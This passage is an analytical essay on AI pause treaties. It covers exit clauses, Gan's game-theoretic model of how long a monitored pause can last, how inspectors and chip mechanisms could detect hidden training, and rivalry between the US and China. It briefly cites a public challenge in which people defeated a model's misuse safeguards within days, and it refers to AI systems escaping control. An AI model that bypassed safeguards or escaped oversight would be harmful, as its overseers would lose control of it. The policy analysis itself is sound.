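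This design suits a government that fears its successors will procrastinate, because the duty stays in force if they do nothing. It is much less suitable for a government that fears it has overestimated the risk. If the risk turned out to be small, either leading power could still keep the limits in force for its own reasons, and the other could escape them only by leaving the agreement.

Finke looked at how eight earlier treaty arrangements ended, including the main nuclear, biological-weapons and climate agreements. None specified the conditions for deciding that it had achieved its purpose and could lapse. They mainly covered what happens when a country wants to leave before the goal has been met.

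Finke therefore proposes four criteria for judging a condition that would raise or remove a limit on training:

- Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to prevent anyone from satisfying it.
- Preservation of sovereignty is how far a country can still act on its own judgement if it changes its mind.
- Verifiability is how clearly everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
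- Precedent is whether similar terms have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks them in that order of importance, assuming that governments see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it. Governments less worried about the danger would care more about sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The grades below are Finke's judgements.

| Condition for ending or relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
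|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| A later body specifies the condition | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

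A fixed time limit is the simplest to verify, but the risk may be no lower when it expires. If companies expected the agreement to lapse, they could spend the final years preparing for a burst of training. A period without accidents is also weak evidence that the limits can be lifted safely, because it shows only that AI was safe while they applied. People who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents on purpose.

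A global project would let its members slow down without fear of falling behind one another. But if an agreement's limits could be lifted only once a particular country joined the project, that country could keep them in force by refusing.

Preparedness, which covers progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI, is the only type that Finke grades high for accuracy. But it is hard to decide when there has been enough progress. If a council of experts decided, governments might disagree with how it weighed, say, unemployment against extinction, and resent being bound by its decision.

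A technical test could mislead. Finke gives the example of an experiment on safeguards against misuse. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers to ten requests, and none succeeded with all ten. When the developer opened a challenge to the public, several people defeated the safeguards within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

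### A five-year agreement and what comes after

Because nobody can yet write a good condition, Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years while a new organization works one out. The condition would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties couldn't agree on the organization's proposal within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

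Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first agreed to study the problem and adopted binding cuts later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did. Binding limits would apply from the first day, and the members would decide later how to relax them.

Finke wants the agreement to end after five years unless the parties consent to extend it. A US president serves four years, so the agreement would outlast the term in which it began. A president who brought it into force with two years left in office would bind the next president for three years. That successor would also face the most important decision, whether to extend the agreement. The default seems to favour letting the limits lapse, since a successor who disliked them could wait for the agreement to expire.

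Fixed terms have a mixed record. New START was extended once and then expired. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. By then almost all the governments that first joined had been replaced, so later governments can choose to keep a treaty they inherit if they still value it. A five-year term gives governments much less time to set up inspections and build trust.

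Five years may also be too short. Scher and colleagues think a pause of that length might reduce the risk substantially but might not leave enough time to solve alignment. Finke assumes a cap on computation but not on research, and expects AI to keep improving under it. At the historical rate of improvement, developers could by the fifth year train models under the cap that would originally have needed 243 times as much computation.

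Parties that wanted to bind later governments more firmly could keep the limits in place until everyone agreed on a condition for relaxing them. Finke prefers to require agreement on the new terms, partly so that they are neither too lax for the more worried countries nor too strict for the others. If the limits continued by default, the most worried country would control the outcome, so others might refuse to sign.

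### What a country must give up to leave

Finke would let a member withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. The notice period is based on how quickly a large data centre can be built. Suppose a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest anyone had built one that large was about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to train again by the time its new rival could start.

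This reasoning is about foreign rivals, but a new government at home could also use the clause to withdraw. If a US president gave notice on taking office on 20 January, the country would be out by 20 May, or by the following January under the MIRI draft. Neither wait is long compared with a presidential term. The requirement of extraordinary events adds little constraint, since both of MIRI's texts let the departing country decide whether such events have occurred.

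Four months is fairly short by the standards of other treaties. Finke notes that it falls at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied. A longer period would make sense if the members could reliably prevent outsiders from building up computing power, or at least anticipate it.

Under the MIRI draft, a country must give a year's notice before leaving. During that year, it must hand over its larger clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, or put them permanently out of use. If it later tries to develop superintelligence, the remaining members may seize or sabotage its chips, or attack its data centres as a last resort. A country would therefore incur a penalty by leaving, whereas Canada avoided one when it left the Kyoto Protocol.

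The surrender clause would be hardest to enforce against the United States and China, the two countries whose future governments matter most. The members could probably cut off a small country's supply of chips and make it give up those it had. But if the United States or China left, the other would have to force a nuclear power to dismantle its AI industry.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties, and mention stronger measures that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. Any of these measures would let other countries cut off a successor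 government's computing power without its cooperation. But that government would also depend on a rival's goodwill while it remained a member. Finke assumes that governments won't accept such arrangements.

If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause entirely, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty banned early exit, which kept governments in it, and limited the size of warships for about fourteen years. It ended for everyone after Japan gave notice, and by then several members had broken it in spirit or outright.

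The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has neither a duration nor an exit clause. If governments adopted it in that form, the presumption against withdrawal in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply. A country might still try to leave by claiming that circumstances had fundamentally changed, as Hungary did unsuccessfully over its dams. Finke thinks this argument would be most plausible if a non-member gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. Governments would surely negotiate an exit clause before signing, and the clause they chose would matter more to their successors than most of the auditing rules.

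### Who bears the cost first

All four proposals begin as fixed-mandate agreements, because a member's ceiling or auditing duty would be the same however many countries joined. But the MIRI agreement lacks the stability that such agreements have in Harstad and Kessler's model, where one country's departure gives the others no reason to leave. Scher and colleagues warn that if one member left to race for superintelligence, others might follow. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

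Audits are closer to the model, because a country that checks its own developers' security gets some protection even if no other country does. Finke's scenario could become a deep agreement after five years if the members then chose a new ceiling based on what would benefit them all.

The ceilings would also take effect too early for a government that wants them to bind only its successors. The MIRI limits would apply as soon as the agreement entered into force, and members would have four months to move their chips. The signing government would immediately face angry companies and falling share prices. In Harstad and Kessler's model, an immediate start makes governments less willing to join.

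The drafts have a good reason not to delay the ceiling on training until after the next election. According to the drafts, the danger could arrive within a few years, and a delay would encourage developers to train as much as they could before the ceiling took effect. Delaying security and governance audits would be less likely to cause such a rush, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* considers these audits ready for use soon because nuclear power and other dangerous industries already have them.

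MIRI's suggested route to its agreement postpones the main burdens. The United States and China would begin with declarations, chip tracking and research on verification. They would then open secure lines of communication and tell each other about large training runs in advance. Limits on training would come only in the third and fourth stages, perhaps under different leaders. But the early steps are mostly voluntary, so a later government could stop at any of them. To bind that government, the first treaty would have to fix the dates of the later stages, which the plan doesn't do.

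### Objections and replies

Chatham House, a research institute in London, concluded in March 2026 that binding coordination is nearly impossible at present. MIRI's researchers don't dispute that political will is lacking now. They reply that governments often reject a policy until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes it possible, and that having a finished text would then save time. This is a reasonable defence of drafting, but it gives no reason to expect such a moment and leaves open what governments should sign in the meantime.

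Some researchers would therefore build on existing bodies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes proposals by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, and by Huw Roberts and colleagues, for overlapping declarations, standards and expert groups instead of a treaty. Such arrangements are much easier to agree on and could lead to firmer commitments. But the next government can ignore them, as it can the summit declarations, which is a defect for a government worried about its successors.

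Critics also fear that the agreement would help authoritarian governments, because it would concentrate chips in monitored facilities and have officials track researchers' jobs. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence itself could concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people, and that narrow legal authority and shared control would limit abuse. That comparison will persuade only people who think superintelligence is feasible fairly soon. Others will mostly see the surveillance. Future governments would also inherit these powers along with the agreement's duties.

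Other critics accept the danger but consider the halt too long. They argue that a short pause might be enough if AI systems could do alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem and more capable ones may not be safe to rely on. They think the stakes are too high to bet on this plan, though they don't claim to have proved that it would fail. They prefer a halt of decades because they are very uncertain how hard alignment is, so evidence of rapid progress in alignment research would weaken their case considerably.

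Waiting for better evidence has its own drawbacks under this design. Once someone has trained a system that can do catastrophic harm, a cap on new training no longer helps much, and governments would have to control how people use existing models. Each year of delay also increases the number of chips inspectors would need to find.

The opposite complaint is that the MIRI agreement is too lenient because it lets countries keep their chips, so a member that decided to violate it could quickly start a forbidden training run. If members destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving other members much longer to respond. Scher and colleagues let countries keep the chips so that people can keep using today's AI, and rely on inspectors to detect a breach early enough for other members to stop it.

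## How long could a pause between rival AI powers last?

If one member of a pause secretly starts training again, the other must find out and restart its own development before it loses its position. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time there would be to respond and finds that it shrinks as the pause continues. In the paper's main example, two governments could keep a pause going for about 19 months.

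### Why a late breach is more dangerous

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. At first, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need twelve months to catch up rather than six, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. In a simplified version, where the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed,

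catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, both measured when the leader stops. If u is 3.9, the follower takes twice as long as the original lead to catch up.

When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. The later a follower breaks the pause, the more chips it has to close that gap. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing capacity, so the pace of research doubles every year. Under these assumptions, the follower would need 12 months to close the gap if it broke the pause immediately, 8.6 months if it waited one year, and 5.7 months if it waited two.

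Inspections can therefore become too slow during a pause even if they take no longer than before. If inspectors need ten months to find a secret programme, the leader can respond in time at the start of the pause. A year later, the follower would overtake the leader before the inspectors reported the programme.

### What each government stands to gain

Gan sets the value of a country's survival at 1 and the value of full strategic control over the other country at 4. The two countries share control equally unless one of them advances and the other doesn't respond in time. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

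| Outcome for a country | Chance of survival × value − cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause (C) | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond in time (T) | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race (R) | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both governments prefer a pause to a race. But without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so they race. Monitoring can change this because a country that discovers a secret advance in time is better off restarting (1.0) than waiting (0.6), which makes its threat to restart believable.

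### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much?

Suppose monitors find secret programmes at a steady average rate, measured in findings per month. The chance that they miss one for a whole window of w months is e^(−rate × w). A country that cheats gets T if they miss it and R if they find it in time, so it prefers to comply if

C ≥ e^(−rate × w) × T + (1 − e^(−rate × w)) × R

Solving this for the rate gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

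rate ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w

The cost of monitoring doesn't appear here because a country pays it whether or not it cheats. It matters when the country decides whether to join. If each unit of the rate costs a country η, it accepts the agreement only if C − η × rate is at least R, so the most monitoring it will pay for is

rate ≤ (C − R)/η

With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Gan sets η at 27, so the highest acceptable rate is 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings per month. The two limits meet when w = 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the losses from deterring a breach exceed what either country gains from the pause. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9.

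| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Cost to each country | Can the pause continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | No, as the gain is only 1.5 |

This amount of monitoring gives only a 32% chance of finding a secret programme in time, which is just enough to make cheating unattractive on average. If a government cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three. Even if both countries spent all they were willing to at the start of the pause, a secret advance would have a 51% chance of success. A government that wants to be safe from a reckless rival would find that risk unacceptable.

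Passing both tests also doesn't guarantee a pause. If each government expects the other to cheat, both will still race.

### What would lengthen or shorten the pause

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which the pause can continue |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
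| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing capacity as the leader and relies on its own research | Never starts |

Matched safety research helps because it makes a pause safer without making a race safer. In Gan's model, it lowers the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% figure in the payoffs, which raises the value of cooperating to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

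Gan assumes a 36-month pause. With monitoring at half the cost, cooperation does not fail at month 31.8, because after that month the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up. A five-year pause, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A for the United States and China, would probably need several of these improvements at once.

In this model, the window shrinks only because computing capacity grows, so it would not shrink if a treaty stopped both countries from adding chips. Neither country would readily accept such a treaty, because people also need chips to use existing AI. Better protection of research secrets is another option, since halving diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

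Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower that was six months behind but had the leader's computing capacity would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is also less than the 6.89 months that Gan's main example requires. If that estimate is right, a pause would need cheaper monitoring to begin.

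### What the model assumes

Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the paper's estimates of the speed of AI progress and the risk of an unrestricted race come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Month 18.9 is therefore an illustration. The paper is a preprint, with no sign of peer review so far.

The leader could cheat too, and Gan assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond. If that time also shrank as computing capacity grew, the pause could end in month 12.4.

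A secret advance may also matter less than the payoffs imply. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that pauses for the full 36 months. But the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it resumes. The payoffs are consistent with this result only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to coerce the leader.

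How much a pause reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on what happens after the first country reaches the most advanced AI. If that country can end the danger from the other's programme, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk from 80% to 7%. If the other programme continues and remains dangerous, the risk after the same pause is 79%.

Gan's game covers a single round of decisions at one review date. Repeated reviews could make cooperation easier, since a country that defected could lose cooperation in later rounds, but false alarms could make it harder. The game also leaves out successor governments. In Harstad and Kessler's model, later governments comply because they want to bind their own successors.

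Present bias would shorten the pause. Suppose a government with β = 0.7 must pay for monitoring now and treats everything else as future. It would pay at most 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, so it would need a window of at least 9.8 months and would stop paying between months 7 and 8. The government that signed the agreement would have wanted payments to continue until month 18.9. This calculation combines β with Gan's model, which neither paper does, but it suggests that a government worried about its successors should fund the inspectors in advance.

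### If a new government sees less danger

Gan keeps each government's beliefs and values fixed throughout the pause. But a 36-month pause that starts at a random point in a US presidential term has a three-in-four chance of running into the next term. Suppose a new government in either country believes that every chance of catastrophe is half as large as its predecessor thought. The figures below apply Gan's formulas to these beliefs and do not appear in the preprint.

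| | Government that signed | New government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if neither, one or both advance | 10%, 20%, 40% | 5%, 10%, 20% |
| Both countries pause (C) | 2.5 | 2.65 |
| Secret advance without a timely response (T) | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Both countries race (R) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Waiting while the rival advances (S) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Gain from cooperating (C − R) | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Shortest workable response window | 6.9 months | 17.8 months |

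Since neither country's window is ever longer than 12 months, the pause fails from the start, whichever country has the new government. That government would still prefer a pause to an open race, so it has no reason to withdraw openly. But it has more to gain by cheating, and a race is a weaker punishment because it thinks racing is fairly safe.

If monitoring stayed at the minimum that deterred its predecessor, cheating would be worth 3.03 to the new government and complying would be worth 2.65. Deterring the new government would require a 50% chance of detection within 12 months. That much monitoring would lower each country's payoff by 1.56, which is more than either gains from the pause.

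Smaller changes of opinion could also shorten the pause or prevent it. If the new government thought the risks were 10% lower than its predecessor did, the pause could last only until about month 13, and if it thought they were 30% lower, the pause could not start. If monitoring cost half as much, a government that thought the risks were half as large as its predecessor did could keep to the pause for almost 11 months.

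A government that is much more worried about the risks can also undermine a pause. If it thinks they are more than 40% higher than in Gan's example, it would rather wait than race, even after discovering that its rival has cheated, so the rival can cheat without fearing discovery.

Gan finds something similar when the payoffs use the simulated risks instead of the chosen ones. A race then carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the leader's threat to restart isn't believable until month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly. The pause works only from then until month 10.4. In a version where a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the pause works only for the first few days.

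Like the treaties in Harstad and Kessler's model, a pause is therefore poorly protected against a "brown" successor.

### How well could anyone monitor a pause?

Governments may refuse to sign an agreement if they can't check compliance, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Nobody has measured how quickly monitors would find a secret AI programme, so there are no real figures yet to compare with Gan's detection rates. But recent assessments indicate which parts of the task are hardest.

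Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide monitoring into three tasks: making sure known chips follow the rules, bringing every new chip into a monitored site, and finding undeclared chips. They think today's technology is sufficient for known chips, partly because inspectors who remain in doubt can cut the power to a whole site. They are also fairly confident about new chips, since so few companies can make them.

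Known chips are harder to check if they stay on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes significant difficulties in confirming that nobody is using them for large training runs, because a state that controls its data centres might make training a model hard to distinguish from running one. Shutting a site down avoids this problem, but people then lose access to existing AI, and that access is a large part of what makes a pause tolerable.

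Koopmanschap and Barten consider undeclared chips the weakest point. They cite Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can help find large data centres. A data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out on a building of its size. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Sites with around 1,000 chips look much like ordinary commercial buildings.

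Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden sites.

A secret programme in Gan's main example could not be tiny. The follower's own research matches what 1.7% of the leader's computing capacity would produce. If the leader had ten million chips, 1.7% would be 170,000 chips, which is above the range that worries Koopmanschap and Barten.

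But monitoring would probably get harder during a pause. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 chips at the start of a pause would need only about 1,100 two years later. Gan's main example, in which the pause ends at month 18.9, holds the cost of monitoring constant. If that cost rose as secret sites became smaller, the pause would end sooner.

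Limits on algorithm research, like those in the MIRI draft, could slow this but are hard to enforce. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Monitors could not reliably find such a small amount. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so anyone trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

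Scher lists 28 ways to check on research, including software that reviews code and the auditors and whistleblowers in the MIRI draft. Some are not ready to use. He guesses that a legal ban would reduce frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. AI systems may soon do much of the research. They would be harder to detect than human researchers because they are easy to copy, but close surveillance of software raises fewer legal objections than surveillance of people.

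*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about the long run. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could eventually detect violations involving thousands of chips. Three of the layers rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these three with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

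The other three layers are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. As one step in that research, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip to check whether the chip was doing what its operator had declared. A treaty would need such checks to work across whole data centres run by uncooperative governments.

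### Rules built into chips

AI chips could themselves block forbidden training, whereas inspectors can only report a breach. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss AI chips with an added security processor. An agreement could use the processor only to prove to other countries what a chip had been used for, or also to enforce rules on what the chip may do.

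Their test of stability resembles Gan's but leaves out the cost of monitoring. If staying in the agreement is worth 1 to a country, the agreement is stable when

value of winning the race × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to defect wins < 1

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. A government then complies as long as defecting first would give it less than a 74% chance of winning. Halving the chance of catastrophe to 5% lowers this limit only to 70%, so a successor that is less worried about AI does far less damage here than in Gan's model. A more ambitious successor is the bigger problem. If it valued winning at 2 and the chance of catastrophe stayed at 10%, the limit would fall to 56%.

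The test probably overstates how stable agreements are, because it treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. A government that would much rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe has less to fear from racing, so it is more likely to break an agreement.

Rules built into chips might shrink the gain from defecting first. A new government that wanted to leave could not switch its existing chips to forbidden training on its own, because any change to the rules would need the approval of all or most of the other members. It could start making chips without the security processor, but that would give other countries time to react. For a government that wants to bind its successors, this is a major advantage over inspections, which a successor can stop at once.

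Even so, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. If one country escaped the rules on its own chips, its rival's chips would still be restricted, and the cheater could build a longer lead. Under verification alone, the rival could start training as soon as it discovered the breach. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in restarting makes the pause end in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. Chip rules would have the advantage if a country could do decisive harm within hours of breaking an agreement, but Aarne and Petrie don't find that plausible at present.

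*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the hardware mechanisms best suited to verifying a treaty mostly still need research or remain speculative, and that the ones governments could deploy today would be of limited use for verification. If the United States and China agreed to a pause soon, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors, whistleblowers and their own intelligence agencies to verify it.

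## Does the self-commitment argument apply to frontier AI?

Harstad and Kessler's model fits wetland protection well because the country that protects a wetland gets most of the benefit, no rival gains an advantage from it, and the wetland will still need protection after several changes of government. None of these conditions is certain to hold for frontier AI.

### Which harms can a country reduce at home?

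The number of countries willing to join a deep agreement depends on the spillover ratio. Nobody has measured it for AI, but we can get a rough idea by asking how much a country's own safety effort would protect it if no other country made any.

A hospital with secure software and good backups is safer from AI-assisted attacks, wherever the attacker lives and whoever built the model. A regulator that tests diagnostic software before hospitals buy it prevents failures in its own country. Other countries also benefit, for example by reading the test results, but much less.

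Loss of control is different, because a system that escaped its developer in one country could do harm in every country. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* counts this among the "borderless" risks. It also notes that many AI safety problems appear locally first, and that rules on nuclear power, aviation and food began within countries before they became international.

The rankings in this table are rough judgements.

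| Harm | What a country can do alone | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on its hospitals or power grid | Make them harder to attack | Low |
| Fraud and similar misuse within the country | Police it, and regulate companies that offer AI there | Low |
| Failures of AI systems in use there | Test systems before use | Low |
| Misuse that crosses borders, such as a new disease | Restrain its own developers, prepare its health service | Fairly high |
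| Loss of control of a system built anywhere | Restrain its own developers | Close to 1 |

Many duties reduce both kinds of harm. If a unit of effort brings a country a benefit of 10 and each of the other countries a benefit of 1, the spillover ratio is 0.1, and at β = 0.7 a deep agreement can have five members. If each of the other countries gains more than about 1.7, the limit falls to three. Self-commitment could therefore bring several countries into a deep agreement on testing the AI systems they use, but it adds no members to one aimed mainly at loss of control.

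A fixed-mandate agreement has the same problem, even though its limit doesn't depend on the spillover ratio. The limit is a percentage increase over business-as-usual restraint, which is proportional to the benefit at home. A country without frontier developers has almost no training to restrain, so an 86% increase in its restraint would achieve almost nothing. The United States and China would benefit considerably at home from restraint, since so many of the developers whose systems might escape are theirs.

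The model also assumes that countries' efforts add up. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* describes "weakest link" problems, in which unsafe development anywhere endangers everyone. Suppose each country is only as safe as the least careful one. On the scale where today's government wants an effort of 1 and expects 0.7, a treaty that held every country to 1 would be worth 0.5 to each government, compared with 0.455 under business as usual. No member would want to leave, because its own safety would fall with everyone else's. Self-commitment could then support universal membership even though the harm is global.

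But that treaty would be fragile in a way the wetlands convention isn't. If one country left anyway, the others would still be making an effort of 1 but getting only 0.7 of the protection. Their payoff would fall to 0.2, so they would want to leave too.

Developers can also move to countries with lighter rules, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* calls "regulatory flight". If a country requires testing of every AI system used there, that rule still protects it after a developer moves abroad, but a limit on training within the country does not. This is another reason to expect many countries to join agreements that regulate the use of AI rather than its development.

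### When restraint helps a rival

In Harstad and Kessler's model, a country's effort never weakens its position against other countries. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. By this measure, a state that slows down while its rival carries on becomes less secure.

We can add a similar term to the environmental model. Suppose that for each unit of safety effort, a country loses half as much in position as it gains in safety. The result depends on when the government bears that loss. These figures come from our extension of the model at β = 0.7, not from either paper.

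| | Effort today's government wants later | Effort its successor would make | Commitment gain | Highest fixed duty it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rivalry | 1 | 0.70 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| Lost position hurts later | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.011 | 0.65 |
| Lost position hurts at once | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.045 | 0.80 |

If the loss to a rival comes later, rivalry halves both the safety effort that today's government wants and the shortfall it expects, so the gain from commitment falls by three quarters. If the loss comes at once, the successor gives it full weight and makes even less effort, so the gain is as large as it would be without rivalry. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* supports the second case, since it treats strategic defeat as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a future one.

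Rivalry therefore needn't weaken a government's wish to bind its successors, but it lowers the duty the government wants to impose on them. Even the highest duty it would accept, 0.80, is only slightly above what its successor would do with no treaty and no rivalry.

Rivalry also makes cheating more attractive. In the earlier example of two countries and a global harm, both complied, but only by a narrow margin. Both would defect if a later loss of position cancelled more than about 23% of the benefit at home.

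Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the rivalry in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or pause. The winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

If the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and the technological uncertainty parameter is 0.1, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both states race. Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

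A state that is well ahead has less reason to race. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike, and C is 2. The leader then pauses, but the follower races because it has a chance to overtake. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar pattern among AI firms, in which a follower always races and a leader may pause until safety improves enough or its rival catches up. In such cases the leader's future governments may need little binding, while the follower, which needs it most, has the least reason to accept it.

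Suppose the rewards of winning come early, the catastrophe comes late, and a future government has a present bias of β = 0.7. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that bias then matters only if C is between about 1.6 and 2.3. If two equally capable states put C at 2, for example, a mutual pause can hold, but the successor behaves as if C were 1.4 and races. Today's government would then have good reason to bind it. Below that range today's government would race too, and above it even the biased successor would be willing to join a mutual pause. Roussel and colleagues don't include successors in the model. They treat each state as a single actor and list the four-year American election cycle among the things they leave out.

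They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would make a pause easier. But much of their evidence about governments comes from 2023 and 2024, including Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked. A race could also make a pause harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

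Some safety work helps a country compete in AI. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* lists research on reliability and on overseeing advanced systems as work that can also make AI more capable. A government racing to develop AI has its own reasons to fund this work, though it may refuse to share the results. Incident reporting, access controls and most safety testing do little for capability, but they don't slow a country's AI development much either. Rivalry is therefore a much stronger objection to a treaty on training limits than to one on testing.

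### If only two or three countries matter

Roussel and colleagues justify their two-state model on the grounds that few countries have the computing infrastructure and talent for superintelligence. If they are right, the usual limit of three members hardly matters. Two leading powers would both join a deep agreement even without present bias, if they expected it to hold.

Self-commitment would then matter mostly for compliance, where the evidence for it is weaker. In the earlier two-country example, moderate present bias determined whether the countries complied only because cheating had a 50% chance of drawing a response. With good enough monitoring, they would comply even without present bias.

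Better algorithms make training cheaper, which could increase the number of countries a treaty needs to include. Roussel and colleagues expect additional competitors to make a pause harder to sustain. A treaty between two powers might need a third member within a few years, and in the earlier example no degree of present bias could hold a three-member treaty together.

### Will there be a successor to bind?

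A government can't bind its successors on frontier AI if the decisive systems arrive before it leaves office. Nobody knows when those systems will arrive. The MIRI draft is based on the view that the danger could come within a few years, while Roussel and colleagues point out that no one is certain superintelligence is possible.

The self-commitment argument depends heavily on when the decisive AI systems arrive. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the systems arrived in 2028, a treaty signed now would not bind any later president before then. If they arrived in 2032, it could bind one, and if they arrived in 2050, it would have to last into the sixth presidential term after this one.

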